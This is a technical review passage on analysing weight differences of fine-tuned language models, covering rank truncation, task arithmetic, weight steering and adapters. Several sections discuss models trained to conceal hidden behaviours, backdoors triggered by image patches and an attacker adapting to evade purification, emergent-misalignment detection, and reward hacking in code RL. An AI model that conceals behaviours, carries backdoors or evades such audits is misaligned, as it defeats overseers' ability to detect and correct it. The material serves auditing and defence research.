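The two terms on the right are the contributions of the behaviour adapter and the concealment adapter to the first singular value, σ₁. If the hypothesis is correct, the behaviour adapter's term should make up nearly all of σ₁ in most matrices.

The order of the terms may also reflect only how long each adapter trained. With eight examples per update and one pass through the data, 40,000 documents give 5,000 updates and 6,000 transcripts give 750. A longer run usually produces a larger product, so M probably dominates the sum more in the document-trained models. This would help explain why truncation works better on them and their stable ranks tend to be lower. A developer who trained the concealment for longer than the behaviour might get the opposite order.

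Another possible explanation for the gap between the two groups is that transcript-trained models are less able to describe their behaviour. The documents state the behaviour explicitly, while the transcripts only demonstrate it. Before any concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%. Even if truncation completely removed the concealment from both groups, transcript-trained models might still rarely confess.

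The average confession rate doesn't show how many of the models confess. If every transcript-trained model confessed in 10.5% of its answers, independently each time, 81% of them would confess at least once in 15 answers, far more than the 18% to 38% that GPT-5 identified. Truncation may restore only part of the earlier openness, or a few models that confess often may account for most of the average. The second explanation is plausible because Sheshadri and colleagues found that most transcript-trained models did not confess reliably even before concealment training. Their confession test also included answers whose opening words they had written, which makes confession easier.

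Testing for the behaviour itself would be more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues measured each behaviour with 50 scenarios designed to provoke it. If the first term contains the behaviour, the truncated model should show it about as strongly as the model with the behaviour adapter alone, even if the truncated model can't describe it. The confession prompts did worst on behaviours that appear only in special contexts, such as hiding messages in synthetic training data, and did well on obvious ones, such as deferring to users. That pattern could arise regardless of where the behaviours lie in the spectrum.

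Adversarial decoding, a method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, matched the performance of rank truncation without editing the weights. It compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next token and exaggerates the difference, which brings out tokens that the fine-tuned model would normally almost never produce. It works without the base model if the reference is a model with a safety prompt. Concealment in these models is apparently weak enough for quite different methods to break it, so its failure under truncation is poor evidence for any particular arrangement of singular terms.

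The same researchers briefly tried truncation on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for numbers with a decimal place, as in advice to do 15.0 push-ups. The adapter's stable ranks were much higher than in AuditBench. At rank one, GPT-5 identified none of the biases in its ten guesses. At ranks two and three it identified three, and only at rank three did it suggest that reward models were involved. This fits the idea that more behaviours need more terms, but three correct guesses are few, and with 52 possible targets some could be lucky. Comparing these results with GPT-5's score on the full model's answers would show whether truncation helped.

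### How many terms to keep

Sun and Troitskii (2026) report in *Shortcuts in the Tail* that keeping the strongest terms can also separate wanted from unwanted learning in full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification tasks whose data contain shortcuts. In a collection of online comments, for instance, those that mention certain social groups are often labeled "toxic", so a model can learn to react to the group's name. They measured reliance on the shortcut as accuracy on examples where it works minus accuracy on examples where it fails.

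Sun and Troitskii then kept between 90% and 5% of the terms in each matrix. The best setting for each of the 12 combinations of model and task reduced the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. These settings kept 5% to 20% of the terms, which is still a lot of directions. In the smallest model, which has a width of 896, 10% of the terms in a square matrix is about 90. The largest reduction, 68%, is about threefold, whereas the abstract mentions a fivefold reduction. Sun and Troitskii picked the best settings using the evaluation results, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

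Two controls suggest that the terms' ranking by strength matters. Keeping the weakest terms destroyed accuracy faster than it closed the gap, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. Neither control rules out that truncation works partly by undoing fine-tuning in general. A random selection usually holds much less energy than the same number of top terms, so the updates being compared differ in size.

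In one experiment from the same study, Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative film review and no positive one, so that fine-tuning would teach the model to rely on the marker. On balanced test data, the fine-tuned model was 51% accurate and the base model 87%. Truncation both closed the gap and raised accuracy, simply because it returned the model to its base. They accept that partial reversion may also explain some of the improvement on the natural tasks. A direct control would be W + λΔW, with λ chosen so that the shrunken update has the same norm as the truncated one. If uniform shrinking closes the gap equally well, the effect doesn't depend on which singular directions are removed.

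Keeping most of the energy in a weight change doesn't guarantee that the behaviour survives. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports an example from models that had learned to carry out an algorithm. Keeping the top 50 terms of the change in each matrix preserved about 88% of the energy, but the models performed at chance. Performance began to recover only with 80 to 100 terms, so an analyst who stopped at 50 would have wrongly concluded that the weight changes did nothing.

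*Spectral Unforgetting* proposes a cut-off that requires no test data. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats ΔW as a signal plus random noise from training, and deletes every term whose singular value falls below a threshold due to Gavish and Donoho. For a square matrix with n rows, and noise with standard deviation s in every entry, the threshold is

(4/√3) × √n × s.

With n = 4,096 and s = 0.00001, the threshold is about 0.0015, and the largest singular value that noise alone would produce is about 0.0013. The formula assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in every entry of the matrix, which is not true of bfloat16 rounding errors. The strongest terms are also not necessarily the ones that affect behaviour, so the threshold is a starting point for choosing a range of k to test, and testing that range is still necessary.

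### Removing a backdoor by principal angles

Choosing terms by strength fails if the behaviour lies in a weak direction. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) choose terms by comparison with a harmless fine-tune. Their models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, describe images and answer questions about them. In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only the component that converts image features into inputs for the language model. After training on 3,000 examples, typically a tenth of them poisoned, the model outputs "you have been hacked lol" whenever an image contains a trigger. The six attacks use triggers such as a patch of noise in a corner or a slight warping of the whole image.

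The defender has the original weights, the suspect weights and 64 clean examples. Eight training steps on the clean examples produce a reference update. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the top k input directions of the suspect update, and R the corresponding matrix for the reference. The SVD

VᵀR = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θₖ)Qᵀ

gives the principal angles θ between the two subspaces. The procedure pairs up the two closest directions, one from each subspace, then the next closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. Two planes in a room that meet in a line have a first angle of zero, because they share that line, and a second angle equal to the angle between the planes. A large angle marks a direction in the suspect update with no close counterpart in the reference.

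The columns of VP whose angles exceed 50 degrees form a matrix D, and the purified weights are

W′ − ΔW DDᵀ.

This generalises deleting a term. If D contained only the singular direction vᵢ, the formula would subtract exactly σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. It leaves W unchanged, unlike projecting the activations.

In the analysis with k = 5, Yang and colleagues compared the backdoored updates with a full harmless fine-tune. Most angles were below 30 degrees, but in every attack one exceeded 70. The singular values were nearly identical to those of the harmless update, so no measure of the spectrum, including stable rank, would have revealed the backdoor.

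Removal with k = 10 reduced attack success from between 82% and 100% to zero in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Each figure comes from 512 test images, so a true rate of up to about 0.6% remains possible. Removal mostly preserved performance on clean images. Scores rose in 15 of the 24 cases and fell in nine, and the largest fall was from 70.2 to 61.4, for LLaVA on question answering after an attack called VLOOD.

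Yang and colleagues also removed the same number of directions from the top-ten subspace, but chose them in other ways. The table shows the attack success that remained after each removal for LLaVA on image captions.

| Attack | Directions removed | Least like the reference | Random (average of 5 draws) | Most like the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 3 | 0% | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| Blended | 5 | 0% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
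| WaNet | 4 | 0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 6 | 0% | 36.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0% | 60.0% | 93.4% |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0% | 42.7% | 4.5% |

Removing the directions most like the reference took out more of the update's energy than the targeted removal did (10% to 26%, compared with 3% to 15%), but usually weakened the backdoor less. In the two cases where it also ended the attack, it damaged the captions. With WaNet, the score on clean images was 110.3, compared with 126.2 after the targeted removal. These comparisons are good evidence that the choice of directions matters more than the amount of energy removed.

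The effect of removing random directions appears to be all-or-nothing, which the averages don't show. For TrojVLM, the standard deviation is 49 points, which fits three draws that left the attack fully working and two that stopped it completely. The random draws came from the same subspace as the targeted directions, so some of them probably included a direction the attack depends on by chance.

The attack rarely succeeded when only the targeted directions were kept. The backdoor depends on both these directions and the ordinary ones around them, so an analyst who tested a direction only by isolating it could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

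Large angles also occur in models without a backdoor. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on four clean fine-tunes, it selected directions for removal in every one. Removing them raised three of the scores and lowered LLaVA's question answering score from 71.0 to 66.9. Some large angles probably arise because a few training steps on 64 examples can't reproduce everything that an ordinary fine-tune learns. The method is useful for removing a suspected backdoor, or as a precaution, but it can't be used to tell whether a model has one.

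The result also depends on the settings. At k = 3, several attacks kept a high success rate, presumably because their directions ranked lower in the update. An attacker who knows the method can also penalise changes outside the reference subspace during training. Against this attack, a threshold of 50 degrees left the success rate above 91% in every test where the backdoor still worked before purification. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees brought the rate back to zero, with little loss of caption quality. But ordinary directions had angles of up to about 30 degrees, so a 20-degree threshold may also remove some of what the model legitimately learned.

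### A protocol with controls

These studies suggest a procedure for testing whether a set of directions produces a behaviour.

1. Measure the behaviour in the base model and the fine-tuned model, using prompts that played no part in finding or labelling the directions. Score what the model does separately from what it says about itself.
2. For k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full rank, run the model with only the top k terms and then with only the complementary part, ΔW minus those terms. For directions chosen in some other way, do the same with the chosen part and its complement.
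3. Repeat the removal with at least 20 sets of random directions, matched for strength.
4. Shrink the whole of ΔW until its norm equals that of each truncated version, and measure the behaviour again.
5. Test unrelated abilities in every edited model, along with any harmless skills that the fine-tune taught.
6. Apply the same edits to a harmless fine-tune of the same base.

A random edit used as a control should change the layer's output as much as the real edit does. Using the same singular value for both doesn't ensure this, because a random input direction is almost perpendicular to any activation (a typical cosine is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions), while a real input direction of ΔW might have a cosine of 0.3 with the activations that matter. The real edit would then change the output about 19 times as much, and the behaviour might survive the random edit only because that edit is weaker.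 A better method is to measure the average length of the change each edit makes to the layer's output on relevant text, then scale the random edit to match. Random combinations of ΔW's own terms, as in the backdoor study, are a stricter control because they lie among the directions that fine-tuning changed.

Testing the complementary part helps avoid mistaking a sufficient direction for the only one. Suppose the fine-tuned model shows a behaviour in 90% of tests, the top four terms alone give 85%, and the complement gives 5%. Then the behaviour depends mainly on those four terms in each matrix. If the complement instead gives 80%, it can also produce the behaviour, so deleting the top terms won't remove it. If both parts give 5%, the behaviour depends on their combination. The two figures need not add up to 90%, because later layers respond non-linearly to each part's output.

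A drop in the behaviour means little if the edit has broken the model, because a model that produces gibberish won't flatter users or print an attacker's phrase. The edit may also have returned the model to its base, which tests of general ability won't detect because the base model passes them too. If fine-tuning taught a model both medical knowledge and a hidden preference for one company's drugs, the edit is informative when the model loses the preference but keeps the medical knowledge.

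## Adding, subtracting and comparing whole differences

Researchers can also work with a weight difference as a whole, without splitting it into directions and labeling them. They join the differences of all a model's matrices into one long vector, called a task vector, which they can add to a model, subtract from it, or compare with the task vector of another fine-tune.

### Three operations on task vectors

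Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Let θ₀ be all the parameters of the base model and θₜ the parameters after fine-tuning on task t. The task vector is

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀,

and the edited model has the parameters θ₀ + λτ, where λ is a scale that the experimenter chooses, usually by testing several values.

Subtracting a task vector (negation) should make the model worse at the task. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the base model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect, so the vector's direction mattered as well as its length.

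Adding two task vectors should give one model that can do both tasks. For pairs of image classification tasks, the combined CLIP models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models.

The third operation is analogy. Suppose one wants to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews but has labels only for Amazon reviews. The vector

τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

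replaces the Amazon style with the Yelp style, where the two text vectors come from training on unlabelled reviews. The edited model did better on Yelp than a model that had learned only from the Amazon labels.

All the vectors have to come from the same base checkpoint. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different tasks were nearly perpendicular, though those from related tasks had higher cosine similarity. They suggested that the vectors interfere so little when added because they are nearly perpendicular.

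### Why addition could work

For a small enough change, the output f of a network is approximately linear in its parameters:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters at the base weights. Replacing τ with τ₁ + τ₂ gives one separate term for each vector, so their effects add up. But τ₂ could still have a large effect on the inputs of task 1. Linearity is therefore not enough for two tasks to coexist, as *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* also points out.

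In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether CLIP models are in this linear regime. They fine-tuned the models on eight image tasks and applied the resulting task vectors to both the real network and its linear approximation. They also fine-tuned the linear approximation directly to get a second set of vectors. The results below are for their smallest model. "Share kept" is accuracy relative to the corresponding single-task models. The last column gives accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector, so lower is better.

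| Model | Eight vectors added | Share kept | One vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
| Real network, ordinary vectors | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Linear approximation, ordinary vectors | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linear approximation, its own vectors | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the second and third rows would be about equal. Their 14-point gap in the first column shows that ordinary task vectors rely on non-linear effects. Still, the linear models kept more of their single-task accuracy when vectors were added and lost more accuracy on a target task when its vector was subtracted, so linearity seems to reduce interference. Adding eight vectors lost nearly a quarter of the accuracy, far more than adding pairs, which scored 98.9%.

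Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a weaker condition called weight disentanglement. On the inputs of task 1, a model with both vectors must behave exactly like a model with τ₁ alone, and likewise for task 2. On all other inputs, it must behave like the base model. They measure violations with the disentanglement error, the share of task 1 inputs whose predicted class changes when τ₂ is added, plus the corresponding share for task 2. In CLIP, this error was small near the base weights and grew once the scales exceeded 1, which fits the common experience that the best λ is below 1.

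Weight disentanglement explains little about why task arithmetic works. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that it is equivalent to the property that defines successful task arithmetic, so it provides a way to measure success but not a cause. They found that pretraining matters. Networks trained from random weights reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding their eight task vectors gave 5.5%, against 5.3% for the untrained network. Training from scratch probably also moves the weights much further, which could account for part of this failure. Their paper leaves open how pretraining produces disentanglement.

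In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to explain what causes disentanglement. They prove that it follows if the model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, and that the corresponding columns of its weight matrices are then perpendicular. They acknowledge that real models rarely separate tasks so cleanly. Their proof also relies on the linear approximation, which failed in the CLIP experiments. As evidence, they show that the angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster tightly around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence of specialised features, because the angles between random columns with 768 entries would also typically be within about two degrees of 90. More usefully, they found that a training penalty that pushes the columns of ΔW towards right angles improved several merging methods.

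*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers another account, based on the model's internal features. It reports that mixing the weights of two fine-tunes from one base approximately mixes their features at every layer. The parameters θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) are the midpoint between θ₀ + 2λτ₁ and θ₀ + 2λτ₂, so the combined model's features should be close to the average of those two models' features. This is also an observed regularity that still needs an explanation, but unlike weight disentanglement, it doesn't require the tasks to have separate inputs. That matters for language models because, for example, a flattering model and a blunt one receive the same questions, so their task vectors can't be separated by input.

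### Interference between singular directions

One long vector conceals where two fine-tunes collide. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, instead take the SVD of each task's ΔW in each layer and compare the directions. They place the output directions of all tasks side by side in a matrix U, the input directions in V, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. Their interference score for the layer is

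‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the absolute values of all entries. UᵀU contains the cosine between every pair of output directions. Directions from one task are perpendicular to each other, so subtracting I leaves only the overlaps between tasks.

If two rank-one tasks have singular values 3 and 2, and their output directions have a cosine of 0.5 and their input directions a cosine of 0.4, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 × (3 + 2) = 1. The score is zero if either pair of directions is perpendicular. This makes sense for perpendicular input directions, because an input aligned with the first task doesn't activate the second. But if the input directions are identical and the output directions are perpendicular, both terms activate together and the second task adds something new to the first task's computation, which may disrupt later layers even though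 the score is zero. For the simple two-vector case, the supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* makes interference proportional to the cosine. The cosine's sign, which the score drops, determines whether the tasks help or harm each other.

Gargiulo and colleagues describe the differences as inherently low-rank because keeping only 3% of the singular terms in each layer, for 20 tasks, lowered average accuracy by just 1.5%. In a square matrix of width 768, 3% is about 23 directions. The experiment shows that these directions are nearly enough for image classification, but the differences could still have a long tail of weak directions like the one other studies found in language models.

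Their merging method, TSV-Merge, keeps the top 1/T of the terms for each of T tasks. It then decorrelates the combined output directions by replacing them with the nearest set of mutually perpendicular ones, does the same for the input directions, and rebuilds the matrix. On the smallest CLIP model, this raised accuracy over plain addition from 70.8% to 85.9% with eight tasks and from 60.5% to 77.1% with 20. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that accuracy rose whenever the procedure lowered the interference score, and that truncation and decorrelation helped more together than their separate effects would suggest. The same edit changes both the score and the accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence that overlap causes the loss.

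Overlap can also be large when the cosine similarity between whole vectors is small. Consider two differences with the same singular directions:

ΔW₁ = 2u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ and ΔW₂ = u₁v₁ᵀ − 2u₂v₂ᵀ.

The products of matching entries add up to 2 − 2 = 0, so the cosine similarity is zero, even though the two fine-tunes reinforce each other along one direction and conflict along the other. Marczak and colleagues (2025), cited in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found such overlap in practice and showed that cosine similarity only weakly predicts the gain from merging.

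### Contrastive weight steering

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. If the training data consist of short, sycophantic answers to simple questions, the vector may make the model both sycophantic and brief. Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, is meant to remove the unwanted part by subtracting a second fine-tune.

The experimenter writes one system prompt that asks for a trait and another that asks for its opposite, and collects the model's answers to simple questions under each. The next step is to fine-tune the base model separately on the two sets of answers, without the system prompts. The steering direction is

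w = θ₊ − θ₋,

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the parameters of the two fine-tunes. The base weights cancel. Suppose the two task vectors are s + b and s − b, where s contains the effects of the shared format and subject matter and b contains the trait. Then w = 2b. One can add a multiple of w to the base model, or to another fine-tune of it, to strengthen the trait, and subtract it to weaken the trait.

Subtracting the task vectors cancels only what the two runs have in common. If the sycophantic answers are also longer than the blunt ones, w also reflects the difference in answer length. Random variation between the runs doesn't cancel either. If it is independent and equally strong in both, its norm in w is about 1.4 times its norm in either task vector. The developers trained LoRA adapters, so one has to subtract the products BA, not B and A separately.

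They compared weight steering with a steering vector computed from activations, using a narrow set of examples for both. The sycophancy tests were further from the training examples than the tests in earlier work, and activation steering was surprisingly weak on them. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the model's answers rather than its tone. The results were similar for a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, and tested on problems in which the suggestion was always wrong.

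For an "evil" persona, weight steering carried over better than activation steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical behaviour that the model had to answer directly. When the model reasoned first, the format of the question made a large difference, and activation steering more often produced reasoning that contradicted the final answer. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model never to refuse school mathematics problems, then tried to restore refusals for harmful questions phrased in the same style. Weight steering restored them, but activation steering with the same refusal examples did not. Mixing refusal examples into the training data also generalised surprisingly far, so weight steering isn't always necessary.

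Weight steering has an advantage in such comparisons because its effect can vary with the input. Its developers acknowledge that they tested only one way of computing activation vectors, used fairly simple tasks, and checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, but they also made little effort to optimise weight steering. They suggest that it works because weight differences are small enough for the model to respond almost linearly. The CLIP results are a reason for caution about this explanation, since those models were also fine-tuned from a pretrained base and the linear approximation still lost much of the accuracy.

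The direction w can also serve as a detector. One computes the task vector τ of a new fine-tune and its cosine similarity with w:

cos(τ, w) = τ·w / (‖τ‖ ‖w‖).

The developers applied this to emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. They built some "evil" directions from answers to personality questions and others from fine-tunes on datasets that cause emergent misalignment. With a few odd exceptions, similarity to an evil direction predicted whether a new fine-tune had used such a dataset or a control dataset. They didn't need to find a prompt that made the new model misbehave.

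The test yields a single number of uncertain reliability, and its developers doubt that anyone could act on that number alone. They also warn that the direction may capture only the kinds of misalignment that people can recognise. The test would also miss a model that forms harmful plans by reasoning while it runs, if training had not moved its weights towards a harmful persona.

### How large a cosine similarity is by chance

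A cosine of 0.05 between two weight differences can be hundreds of times larger than expected by chance, even though in three-dimensional space it would mean that the two vectors are practically unrelated.

To derive the chance level, take a fixed vector and a random one, both of length one, with n coordinates. Rotating both together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can turn the fixed vector until it is (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so the average square of the first one is 1/n. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

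1/√n.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has n = 4,096² = 16,777,216 entries, so the chance level for the cosine, 1/√n, is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. For a whole model with 7 billion parameters, it is about 0.000012. Task vectors described as "nearly perpendicular" can therefore be much more similar than chance would predict. In a model with 100 million parameters, a cosine of 0.03 would look like zero on most plots but is 300 times the chance level.

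Two fine-tunes can exceed this level by a wide margin without sharing any behaviour, though, because real weight differences are not random vectors. The most obvious cause is a common format. Suppose two task vectors are s + b₁ and s + b₂, where s has length 1 and comes from the shared chat template, and the behaviour components b₁ and b₂ each have length 3 and are perpendicular to s and to each other. The template alone then produces a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, about 400 times the chance level for a single matrix.

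A shared base model has a similar effect, because it shapes both the inputs and the gradients from which training builds ΔW. If the inputs mostly vary within 100 dimensions and the gradients within another 100, each update effectively has 100 × 100 = 10,000 free coordinates. If these dimensions are the same for both fine-tunes, the chance level rises to 0.01, about 40 times the naive figure.

Using the same random seed for two LoRA runs can also raise the cosine between their weight differences, because both runs start from the same matrix A. If A hardly changes during training and its rows are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between B₁A and B₂A equals the cosine between B₁ and B₂. At rank 16, each B has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so the chance level is 1/256, or 0.0039.

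An auditor therefore needs a higher threshold than 1/√n. A better reference is the distribution of cosines for harmless fine-tunes with the same base model, format, adapter rank and seed policy, so the control datasets in the misalignment experiment were essential. It also helps to first remove what the weight differences have in common. Contrastive subtraction does this for w, and *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* describes a merging method by Xiong and colleagues (2024) that subtracts a shared "redundant" vector from all the task vectors. Even then, a low cosine with an evil direction doesn't rule out evil behaviour, because the model may have learned it through different weights.

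### A high-rank difference that works as a control

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used the difference between two RL-trained models to control how the models write programs. In competitive programming, a solution has to be both correct and fast enough for large inputs. The researchers trained separate copies of one model with rewards of varying strictness. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, so a slow brute-force program can earn it. The strictest required a program to pass every test, which a slow brute-force program fails to do.

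Stricter rewards changed how the models failed but did not make them solve more of the hard problems. In one comparison, with three seeds each, programs exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts after training with tests of up to 1,000 characters. After training with all tests, that share fell to 8.7%, while wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5% to 49.0%.

Zheng and colleagues then moved along the line between a loosely and a strictly trained model:

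θ(α) = θ_loose + α(θ_strict − θ_loose).

Values of α between 0 and 1 reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise required a series of training runs, and values outside that range extended it. Above 1, programs exceeded the limits even less often than those of the strict model, but wrong answers became more frequent. Below 0, the reverse happened. The share of solved problems stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, the models increasingly ran out of tokens before they produced a usable answer. The pattern held in three settings (reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and work in a terminal) and in both the main 32-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, although the smaller model tolerated less extrapolation.

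At α = 2, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as those of the strict model (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). This figure covers only the 141 problems that both models solved, so it excludes any that the model failed because of extrapolation. Although the total number of problems solved stayed flat, which ones were solved varied with α. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solvable at every α, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some values.

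Zheng and colleagues present this as a way to suppress a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed reward. It does reduce the number of slow programs, but often replaces them with wrong answers or crashes. When they compared the loosest and strictest rewards problem by problem, this happened in 43.7% of the cases where the loosely trained model had exceeded a limit. Some of the slow programs had been wrong all along, but reclassifying them did not remove the trade-off. Extrapolation also depends on which models are used as endpoints. With one model trained to succeed on the first attempt and another to succeed at least once in eight, interpolation worked smoothly, but α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 gave worse results on both measures.

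The difference between the two models was far from low-rank. The ten largest singular values in each layer held only 10% to 19% of the variance (called energy in earlier sections), and even the top fifth of directions held less than 80%. But the difference wasn't pure noise, since the top ten directions of a random 5,000 × 5,000 matrix would hold about 0.8%. Both training runs add their own random variation to the difference, which probably makes its spectrum flatter than that of the behavioural change alone.

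A difference can therefore work as a control without being low-rank. For a single layer with a given input, the output at α is

W_loose x + α ΔW x,

and this holds whether ΔW has one direction or thousands. The experimenter turns one dial that scales all of them together. Success with the dial is consequently no evidence that a few singular directions contain the behaviour, and a high rank is no evidence that the behaviour is out of reach. To find out whether fewer directions would do, one would have to truncate the difference and repeat the measurements.

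Zheng and colleagues narrowed down which layers caused the shift in behaviour by exchanging blocks of layers between the two models. Almost all of the 64 layers contributed about equally to the squared weight change, around 1.6% each, so a map of the largest changes would not have shown which layers mattered. But exchanging the middle 32 layers reproduced the full shift, and eight layers near the centre accounted for roughly half of it. The first 16 and last 16 layers had almost no effect.

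## When a small adapter is equivalent to a steering vector

Zheng and colleagues controlled a model with a weight difference that had thousands of directions. Some fine-tunes are so much simpler that adding one fixed vector to the residual stream reproduces most of their effect. Whether this works depends on which matrix the adapter changes and how much the adapter's output varies from token to token. This matters for the rank-one adapters that researchers train to study emergent misalignment and reasoning, because a steering vector has only an output direction to interpret, while an adapter also has an input direction.

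### Biases, vectors and rank-one adapters

A linear layer with matrix W can also have a bias, a fixed vector c that it adds to every output, giving Wx + c for input x. Suppose W is the attention output projection or the MLP down-projection, the two matrices that write to the residual stream. Changing the bias from c to c + v then adds v to the stream at every token, exactly as a steering vector v does at the same point. This holds only if the layer's output goes straight into the stream. In Gemma 3, a normalisation step comes in between and rescales v by a different factor at each token.

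*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses full fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors in the same form, as a term added to a layer's output. For an input x and a scaling factor m, full fine-tuning adds m(ΔWx + Δc), LoRA adds mBAx, and a steering vector adds mΔc. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a steering vector has 4,096 trainable numbers, half as many as a rank-one adapter.

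A rank-one adapter on one of these two matrices adds b(a·x), a steering vector whose strength varies by token. Let μ be the average of a·x over tokens, and s its standard deviation. The output then splits into a constant part μb and a varying part (a·x − μ)b, which averages to zero. The mean squared length of the output is (μ² + s²)‖b‖², so the constant part carries a share of

μ² / (μ² + s²).

A rank-one adapter adds a fixed vector multiplied by a·x, where x is the input. If a·x has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the constant part makes up 25/25.25, or 99%, of the adapter's mean squared output, and the adapter is practically a steering vector. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2, the share is 0.25/4.25, or 6%. If a·x is also normally distributed here, it is negative at about 40% of tokens, where the adapter pushes the model in the opposite direction to its average.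 For an adapter of higher rank, the constant part is ΔWx̄, where x̄ is the average input, and its share is ‖ΔWx̄‖² divided by the mean of ‖ΔWx‖².

An adapter and a steering vector can behave differently even when the constant part accounts for a high share of the adapter's mean squared effect. For example, if a·x is 5 at 999 tokens and −5 at one, that share is 99.6%, but the token at −5 could be a backdoor trigger.

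### How training can find a constant

A LoRA adapter usually has no bias term, so its output can be nearly constant only if some part of its input is nearly constant. Language models often have such inputs. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found coordinates of the residual stream that are large for most tokens, regardless of the text, such as coordinate 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B and coordinate 1572 in Qwen3-Next.

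Suppose such a coordinate has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. If the input vector a is 0.1 in that position and zero elsewhere, a·x has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Training can also find this vector easily, because the gradient for a at each token is a multiple of x. If a push along b helps at most tokens, the gradient contributions from the large coordinate add up, while those from coordinates that change sign partly cancel.

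The even larger "massive activations" that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* are less useful for this purpose because they occur at only a few tokens, mainly the first token and the first full stop or line break. An adapter that read them would add its vector at those tokens and hardly anywhere else. They do act as constants, though. One coordinate in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to their mean values left the model's accuracy at 68.9%, while setting them to zero cut it to 36.8%.

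Even with coordinates that are large at most tokens, two things complicate the equivalence. First, the learned weights in the normalisation steps shrink these coordinates before any matrix reads the stream. Qiu and colleagues give an example of a weight of 0.006, where the average is about 1. Second, the two matrices that write to the stream take their inputs from attention heads and MLP neurons, so an adapter on either matrix needs nearly constant values among those inputs to produce a nearly constant output.

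Attention heads can provide them. Many tokens attend mostly to the same few tokens with massive activations, and Sun and colleagues found that this adds an implicit bias to the attention output. Summing many ordinary coordinates can also produce a nearly constant value. If 100 independent neurons each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Multiplying the sum by 0.05 gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the first case above.

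### Where the equivalence fails

Even a constant output isn't a steering vector if the adapter is on a query, key, gate or up-projection matrix. Adding a constant c to a query changes its score with each earlier token by c·k, where k is that token's key. This changes which tokens the head attends to, so the effect depends on the text. Adding c to every key shifts all of a query's scores equally, and the softmax cancels the shift, unless the model uses rotary position encoding, as most current models do. In that case the shift varies with the distance between tokens, so the head attends more to tokens at certain distances. In the MLP, each neuron's up value is multiplied by its gate value, and both vary by token, so adding a constant to either one has a varying effect on the residual stream.

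The value matrix is an exception. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a constant c added to every value passes through attention unchanged, and the output projection W_O maps it to the fixed vector W_O c.

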